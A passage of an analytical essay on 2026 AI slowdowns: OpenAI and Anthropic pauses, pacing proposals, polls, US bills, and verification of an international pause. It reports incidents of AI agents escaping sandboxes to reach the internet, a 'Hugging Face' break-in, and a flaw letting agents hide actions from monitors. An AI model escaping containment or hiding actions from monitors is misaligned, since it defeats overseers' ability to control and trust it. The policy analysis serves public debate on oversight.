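The pause that OpenAI's leaders later said happened in September was a separate one. Around 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its sealed environment and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand (Doan, in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*). Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the safeguards OpenAI had added after July had not been enough.

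OpenAI abandoned that model and paused training with tools on its most capable models. It then had teams of agents attack its new defences, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed the training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

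| What the company held back | When | For how long | Cost, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | About four months | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models near release | From July | Two weeks | Astra some weeks late |
| OpenAI: largest planned run | Until 28 August | Not published | "Great cost and delays" to research overall |
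| OpenAI: training with tools on its most capable models | September | 11 days | "A real competitive cost" |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | "Costly delays" |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | No end date | "Costly delays" |

### The call for everyone to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

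He also said he had not wanted to slow down in 2023 because models then had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to correct, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a reasonable case for slowing down late, but, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that wait too long may no longer want to slow down. Some people inside the industry also saw the problem early. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague there realised from new results that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. OpenAI's first safety pause came three years later.

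Amodei proposed action first by individual companies, then by companies and governments in democracies, and finally between democracies and authoritarian states such as China. The first step relies on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work similarly inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. A later White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry.

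Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call. So did Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed a "deliberate pace", according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already leaned towards a joint pause in January. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping, and wrote that progress would still be fast, but slower than it could have been. He had raised the idea of a voluntary pause across companies with his staff shortly before Amodei's essay appeared.

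### Measuring and limiting progress

To slow down together, companies need a shared way to tell how far each has got. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common capability thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, judging each word from the ones before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

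A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower scores mean better predictions, so developers could agree not to go below a certain score until they had demonstrated particular safeguards.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki admits. One reason is that models split text into different units. If one model divides a passage into 100 pieces and another divides it into 130, they could score 8 and about 5 even if they predict the whole passage equally well. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a common unit. A harder problem is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which reinforcement learning improves, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar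 cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. It would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better.

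Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety research can continue during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the period.

If every model has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, a company can complete at most 26 rounds of self-improvement in a year. The limit falls to six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait would do little to slow a company that needs several months to build each model, particularly since its older models can keep working. It would begin to matter only once recursive self-improvement had become much faster.

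A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They said developers should therefore agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI becomes, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They said OpenAI had been making such decisions without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards.

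### What the companies kept doing

Both companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of Mythos and Fable, two of its top models, on 9 November. OpenAI launched Astra between its two pauses but initially restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The companies also kept using AI to speed up their research. In early September OpenAI reported that its agents produced more than three days' worth of research for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI (Business Standard). Slowing down may therefore have meant that progress sped up less than it otherwise would have.

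Competitors had less reason to slow down. Meta was speeding up when OpenAI announced its first pause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, the last on 18 November. In September, one of its managers had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

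Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before announcing the delay. Investors valued it at as much as $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Can outsiders check a pause?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original plan to begin pretraining in November, and outsiders may not see pretraining begin in January either. Tech Trenches argues that the public has only the company's word for both dates, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also draws the line between safety research, which the waiting period allows, and capabilities research, which it forbids. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a method for making a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful.

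Even so, the delay is probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring lawsuits. But the prospectus described it as a business risk, and Amodei's essay presented it as a safety measure only weeks later. The news did not seem to worry investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds had to buy them that day.

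Embedded evaluators could resolve much of the doubt about dates if they saw a company's training plans in advance and could publish what they found. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, have already discovered a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Evaluators also depend on the company's permission. If Anthropic ended their access, the public would learn that something had changed but would no longer know what was happening inside the company.

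Some critics also doubt the companies' motives. When Altman discussed a voluntary pause with staff in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Slowing research could have freed some computing power for customers. But the shortage came from demand for Astra, which OpenAI released after its first pause, so the shortage cannot easily explain that earlier pause.

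OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort and said that more researchers would have left without it. Amodei says that when new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. If scarce researchers prefer careful employers, caution benefits a company immediately, so even a greedy company has a reason to be careful.

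### Is 14 days enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of self-improving models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would postpone this by only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading the second essay he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

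Häggström's six generations are a guess, which he considers optimistic. Over those six generations, the rule Amodei has adopted would add 84 days, well short of the year or two he hoped to gain. The rule he wants Congress to pass would require waits of 60 to 90 days, adding 360 to 540 days over the same period. That is about what he asked for, so it might be enough by his own standard.

Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has said that pacing should mean taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. This is a better test than any fixed number of days, but the companies would still have to judge for themselves when they had met those standards.

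Häggström wants the companies to stop even if no one follows, and to use their decision to warn the public. Scott Alexander has argued against this proposal, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have criticised his reasons. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are large and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz fairly complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that things will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. If safety is likely to be much harder than Amodei expects, his other two reasons are weaker, because an uncontrollable AI would be a disaster whoever built it.

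### Should companies set the pace?

One objection to letting even sincere companies set their own pace is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so the pace that is best for a company will be too fast for everyone else.

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a dangerous model. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but their essay relies on agreement between developers. Diario TI notes that it gives governments no particular role, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits.

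Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has the opposite worry about Amodei's plan. He says Amodei pays great attention to keeping AI under control but none to controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that only the largest companies could afford the lawyers needed to comply, which would protect them from new competitors. A law that applied only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but could still make it harder for one to catch up.

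### Why a greedy company might slow down

The slowdowns refute the simplest form of the greedy argument, in which a developer never gives up even a few weeks while its rivals are working. They are more consistent with the version in the worked example.

If the gain of 10 from step six comes in evenly over the six months before a newer model replaces this one, a developer that delays by six weeks loses about 2.3. With a rival going ahead anyway, the step adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, which is an expected loss of 4 for the developer. Safety work during the delay would offset the 2.3 if it removed 0.46 of those 0.8 points, a little over half. A purely selfish developer that expected to remove at least that much would therefore wait six weeks and then take the step. It would not refuse altogether, because it would then lose the full 10.

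OpenAI's two pauses fit this pattern well. Each began after the company's own systems had escaped, when the danger to the company was immediate, and ended once it had repaired the faults it knew about. The accidents cost OpenAI money for investigations and damaged its reputation, so it had reason to pause even without much concern for the distant future.

Anthropic's slowdown is harder to explain this way, because no accident prompted it. Anthropic also could not have been confident of keeping its lead, unlike the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, which slows down when its lead is safe. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", and Google was releasing models quickly. The delay did cost little at first, because a model that has not begun pretraining brings in no money for months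 and Anthropic had just released new versions of its best products.

Holding back Mythos is better evidence of restraint. Anthropic had a working model and delayed selling it widely for about four months, losing much of its lead. It also avoided being blamed for a major attack by criminals using Mythos, so self-interest may explain part of this decision too. The freeze on general releases that Amodei announced in November could become stronger evidence if it lasts while competitors keep selling comparable models.

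The companies' records give mixed support to the premise that today's decision-makers cannot bind later ones. OpenAI slowed Astra in 2026 because of a rule it had first published in 2023, though it is now rewriting that rule. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition made it harder to keep, even though Amodei was still in charge.

Leaders of both companies say they would give up superintelligence under some conditions. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build it than surrender human control of the future, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Neither company has said what evidence would convince it that its condition had been met.

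## Public calls for a pause and the response of governments

People outside the AI companies have been asking for a pause since 2023, and for three years governments did almost nothing in response. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for several weeks, but for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. Members of Congress have since introduced a bill that would stop frontier development altogether, but it has not become law.

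### Three open letters

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The first signatories included more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, among them Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If the laboratories refused, the letter asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). It also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders" (copy on Longterm Wiki).

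No laboratory paused and no government stepped in. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. He may still have meant what he signed, since in a trust game a player who wants everyone to stop will still race if he expects the others to continue.

The institute tried again in October 2025, this time without a fixed period. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, who advises Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Russell, who signed this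 one too, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does fit the usual meaning of a moratorium, though. As with editing human embryos, nobody has specified who would declare that the conditions had been met.

Employees of frontier AI companies published the third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to slow automated AI research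 across the industry, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

This was a much smaller request than the other two, because it asked only for the means to slow down later. The people who signed it stood to lose income from a slowdown, which makes their signatures more informative than those of actors and bishops.

On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published their own letter, available on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and asked the companies to arrange it, while the companies' employees were asking the government to act.

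### What the polls found

The most quoted poll is the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the poll described as fast and unregulated. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because it counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure.

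The full report, Future of Life Institute (2025), also found that a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. Many Americans therefore seem to want a halt but believe that societies don't choose to stop. This makes them less likely to spend time campaigning for a halt.

An organisation that campaigns for a ban has an interest in its poll's result, but pollsters without that interest have also found a lot of unease. In a September 2026 poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The match with the institute's 64% is a coincidence, since a person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting to prohibit anything. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for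 the government to keep AI under human control.

Support for a halt depends heavily on how the question is worded. In early September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% were against. A week later, CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

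These answers are compatible, because people can oppose superintelligence and still want better versions of the tools they use. But "slow down" and "stay ahead of China" conflict unless China slows down too, so the two polls suggest that the public wants a joint slowdown. It is much less clear what the public would want if China refused.

More Americans worry about AI causing hacking and job losses than about it causing extinction. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

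It is harder to tell how much any of this affects votes. In one exit poll from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is high for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections. But the question combined two subjects, and a voter can call several issues major, so the poll doesn't show where AI ranks against prices or health care. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash against data centres largely to electricity bills, noise and other local nuisances. Greedy voters would be expected to resist problems like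 these, which they can already see.

### The order that switched off two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners worldwide, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

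Another company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. An administration official said the government had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and Anthropic had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. But a person close to Anthropic said in the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both accounts could be true if different officials were involved, but neither comes from a neutral party.

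On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted for longer. Both models were back after several weeks, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The order forced a halt to the use of two models, but it was not a pause on advancing capabilities. It left Anthropic free to train a successor, although losing access to its best models may have slowed its research. The order also applied to only one company. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes Anthropic's claim that people could already reproduce the flagged weakness in rival systems, which remained on sale.

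The order's legal basis was shaky. The department relied on a 2018 law about exports of new technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model as a controlled technology in this way, and for years it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

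Still, the episode shows that a government can stop a frontier developer. Ten days after issuing an executive order that favoured voluntary partnerships, the government got two of the world's most capable models switched off within hours. It acted because officials saw an immediate danger that foreign spies would use the models, and because the cost fell on Anthropic. This is the kind of intervention we would expect from a society that chooses greedily. The government has not used comparable force against a danger that is still some years away.

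### Washington's answer to the call for pacing

When Amodei and the other chief executives called for a slower pace in September, Trump refused to help. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (KMXT, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

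Johnson's suggestion doesn't address the reason the companies gave for asking. If each would slow down only when its rivals did, telling them to act individually wouldn't change what they do. A binding rule would be most useful then because it would apply to all of them at once.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page document asks for:

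1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It says it might later make sense to turn the measures into law.

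The accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one, so a developer could satisfy all four layers without slowing down. The third layer is the most useful for a slowdown, because outside evaluators who learn to check a company's safety controls could later check its pace too.

At the signing Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. This matches the winner-takes-all case in Roussel and colleagues' model, in which evenly matched rivals must fear catastrophe more than in the other cases before they will pause together. In this model, a president who believes that the winner takes everything and that the catastrophe is a hoax has no reason to pause, whatever China does.

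### China and the United Nations

In his September essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and continued limits on selling it advanced chips. Responding to the second request, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

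The Soviet Union objected similarly to the American atomic offer of 1946, which would have left the United States ahead during the riskiest part of the process. Amodei wants an American lead because it would give American companies room to slow down. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead makes the side that is behind less willing to pause, so a policy that helps the United States slow down may give China less reason to do the same.

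Other governments were more receptive. In the week of 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre also wants each country to bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. If enough large markets did this together, it would resemble the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol. Most of the 22 countries do not build frontier models, so their declaration requires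 little of them, and it does not bind the United States or China.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the result of their earlier meetings more modestly, as an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. These measures are comparable to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which limited no weapons but let each side explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

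Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

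Xi sounds more favourable to a pause than Trump, but a country that expects to be second gains more from a slowdown, particularly one that lets it catch up. Xi has not publicly offered to stop any Chinese project. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to strain the improvement in relations.

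### The bills before Congress

The first AI moratorium that Congress seriously considered would have banned state AI laws for ten years. It was part of a 2025 budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Most of the 2026 bills would instead regulate AI.

| Bill | Introduced | Main effect | Would it stop development? |
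|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | 25 March | No new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | Indirectly, by limiting new compute |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Audits of frontier developers, with an emergency power to suspend their work | Only in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Developers must keep a way to shut their systems down | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23–24 September | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes |

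The last of these, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI until the department had enough staff and had written its rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher.

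During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any covered system, or release one they had already built. They could presumably keep selling the models they had already released, which would reduce the harm to the market leaders. But the ban on modifying systems, read literally, would also stop developers from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. People who broke its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding people in virtually every economically relevant domain, and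 today's best models arguably meet a good part of it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, but said it was unlikely to pass in the old Congress.

The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because a Republican, Jay Obernolte, wrote it with a Democrat, Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would give a firmer legal basis to a power like the one used against Anthropic in June, and extend it from releasing models to developing them. The word "imminent" would seriously limit that power if, as with mirror life, there are few reliable signs of danger before it is too late.

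#### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

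A greedy, short-termist society probably wouldn't choose to halt or reverse progress toward superintelligence. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democrats as divided over licensing, liability and taxes, and predicts that hearings will come before laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to keep stronger state laws in force and add audits of recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte has not accepted the changes. On 4 December 2026, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported no consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

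Limits on selling chips to China are among the measures most likely to pass, and the leaders of both parties in the House support them. Congress may therefore slow China's AI before it slows any American company's. Those limits could one day help enforce an agreement, but without one they mainly widen the American lead.

### Why opinion has not become policy

One reason is that the gains from continuing go mostly to a few companies, while the gains from stopping are spread across the public. Suppose a one-year pause would cost each of six companies $10 billion and would be worth $600 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $204 billion and the companies would lose $60 billion. But each company would have reason to spend heavily to prevent the pause, while no citizen would expect $600 worth of effort to change the outcome.

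The US government has its own stake in the AI industry. According to the Associated Press, Trump sees the industry as an engine for the stock market. Fudan University notes that in May the US military signed agreements with eight technology firms to use their AI on classified networks.

Investors have also committed money they are unlikely to recover unless progress continues. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May. These investors will lobby Congress against a halt, and there will be more of them the longer the government waits. Germany eventually had to compensate its nuclear companies for its nuclear phase-out, and frontier AI developers could ask for far more.

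Voter indifference was a good explanation in 2023 for why governments had not paused AI, but it fits the 2026 elections less well. The remaining explanation is that voters have mostly asked for things a politician can deliver without stopping frontier AI, such as cheaper electricity and protection for jobs. A candidate can satisfy many of these voters by opposing a local data centre.

In official statements, leaders give fear of China the most weight, and they seem to feel it more strongly than voters do. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents called competing with China highly important, while about 80% said the same of keeping AI under human control. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that this fear rules out even a limited, coordinated slowdown, because neither side could confirm that the other was complying. He recommends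 rules that each country would want to follow whatever the other did, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. But a general who thinks human approval makes his weapons too slow would not want to follow that rule, so Amir's alternative also needs some trust.

Amir is right that mistrust is the main obstacle between the two governments, but it does not explain why the United States has done so little at home. Mandatory audits and incident reports would slow American companies only slightly, and Congress could require them without China's cooperation.

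### What has begun to change

The Hugging Face break-in did more to prompt action than three years of letters calling for a pause. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and most of the bills and statements above followed it. The break-in made part of the danger immediate enough for short-sighted people to notice. The response is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and interest could fade if the companies go a year without another serious incident.

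Restrictions on AI now have more bipartisan support than most issues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because states had begun passing their own.

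In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement, which began in 1980 and never won a freeze, though the House passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, seven years after the movement began. In September, Amodei warned about AI agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

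## Three designs for an enforceable international pause

Amir objected to a joint slowdown because neither the United States nor China could confirm that the other was complying. Anyone who designs an international pause has to solve this problem. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would ban large training runs, possibly for decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI improve under joint supervision until it matched the best human experts, then hold it there for five years. The "hardwired pause", an idea from October 2026, would replace chips that can train new models with chips that can only run approved ones.

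### Why chips are the point of control

Building a frontier model takes algorithms, data and compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the data centres this requires are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

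*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an AI chip supply chain that depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. ASML builds about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so it would notice an unexplained customer. A government that wanted to make frontier chips in secret would first have to reproduce much of this industry.

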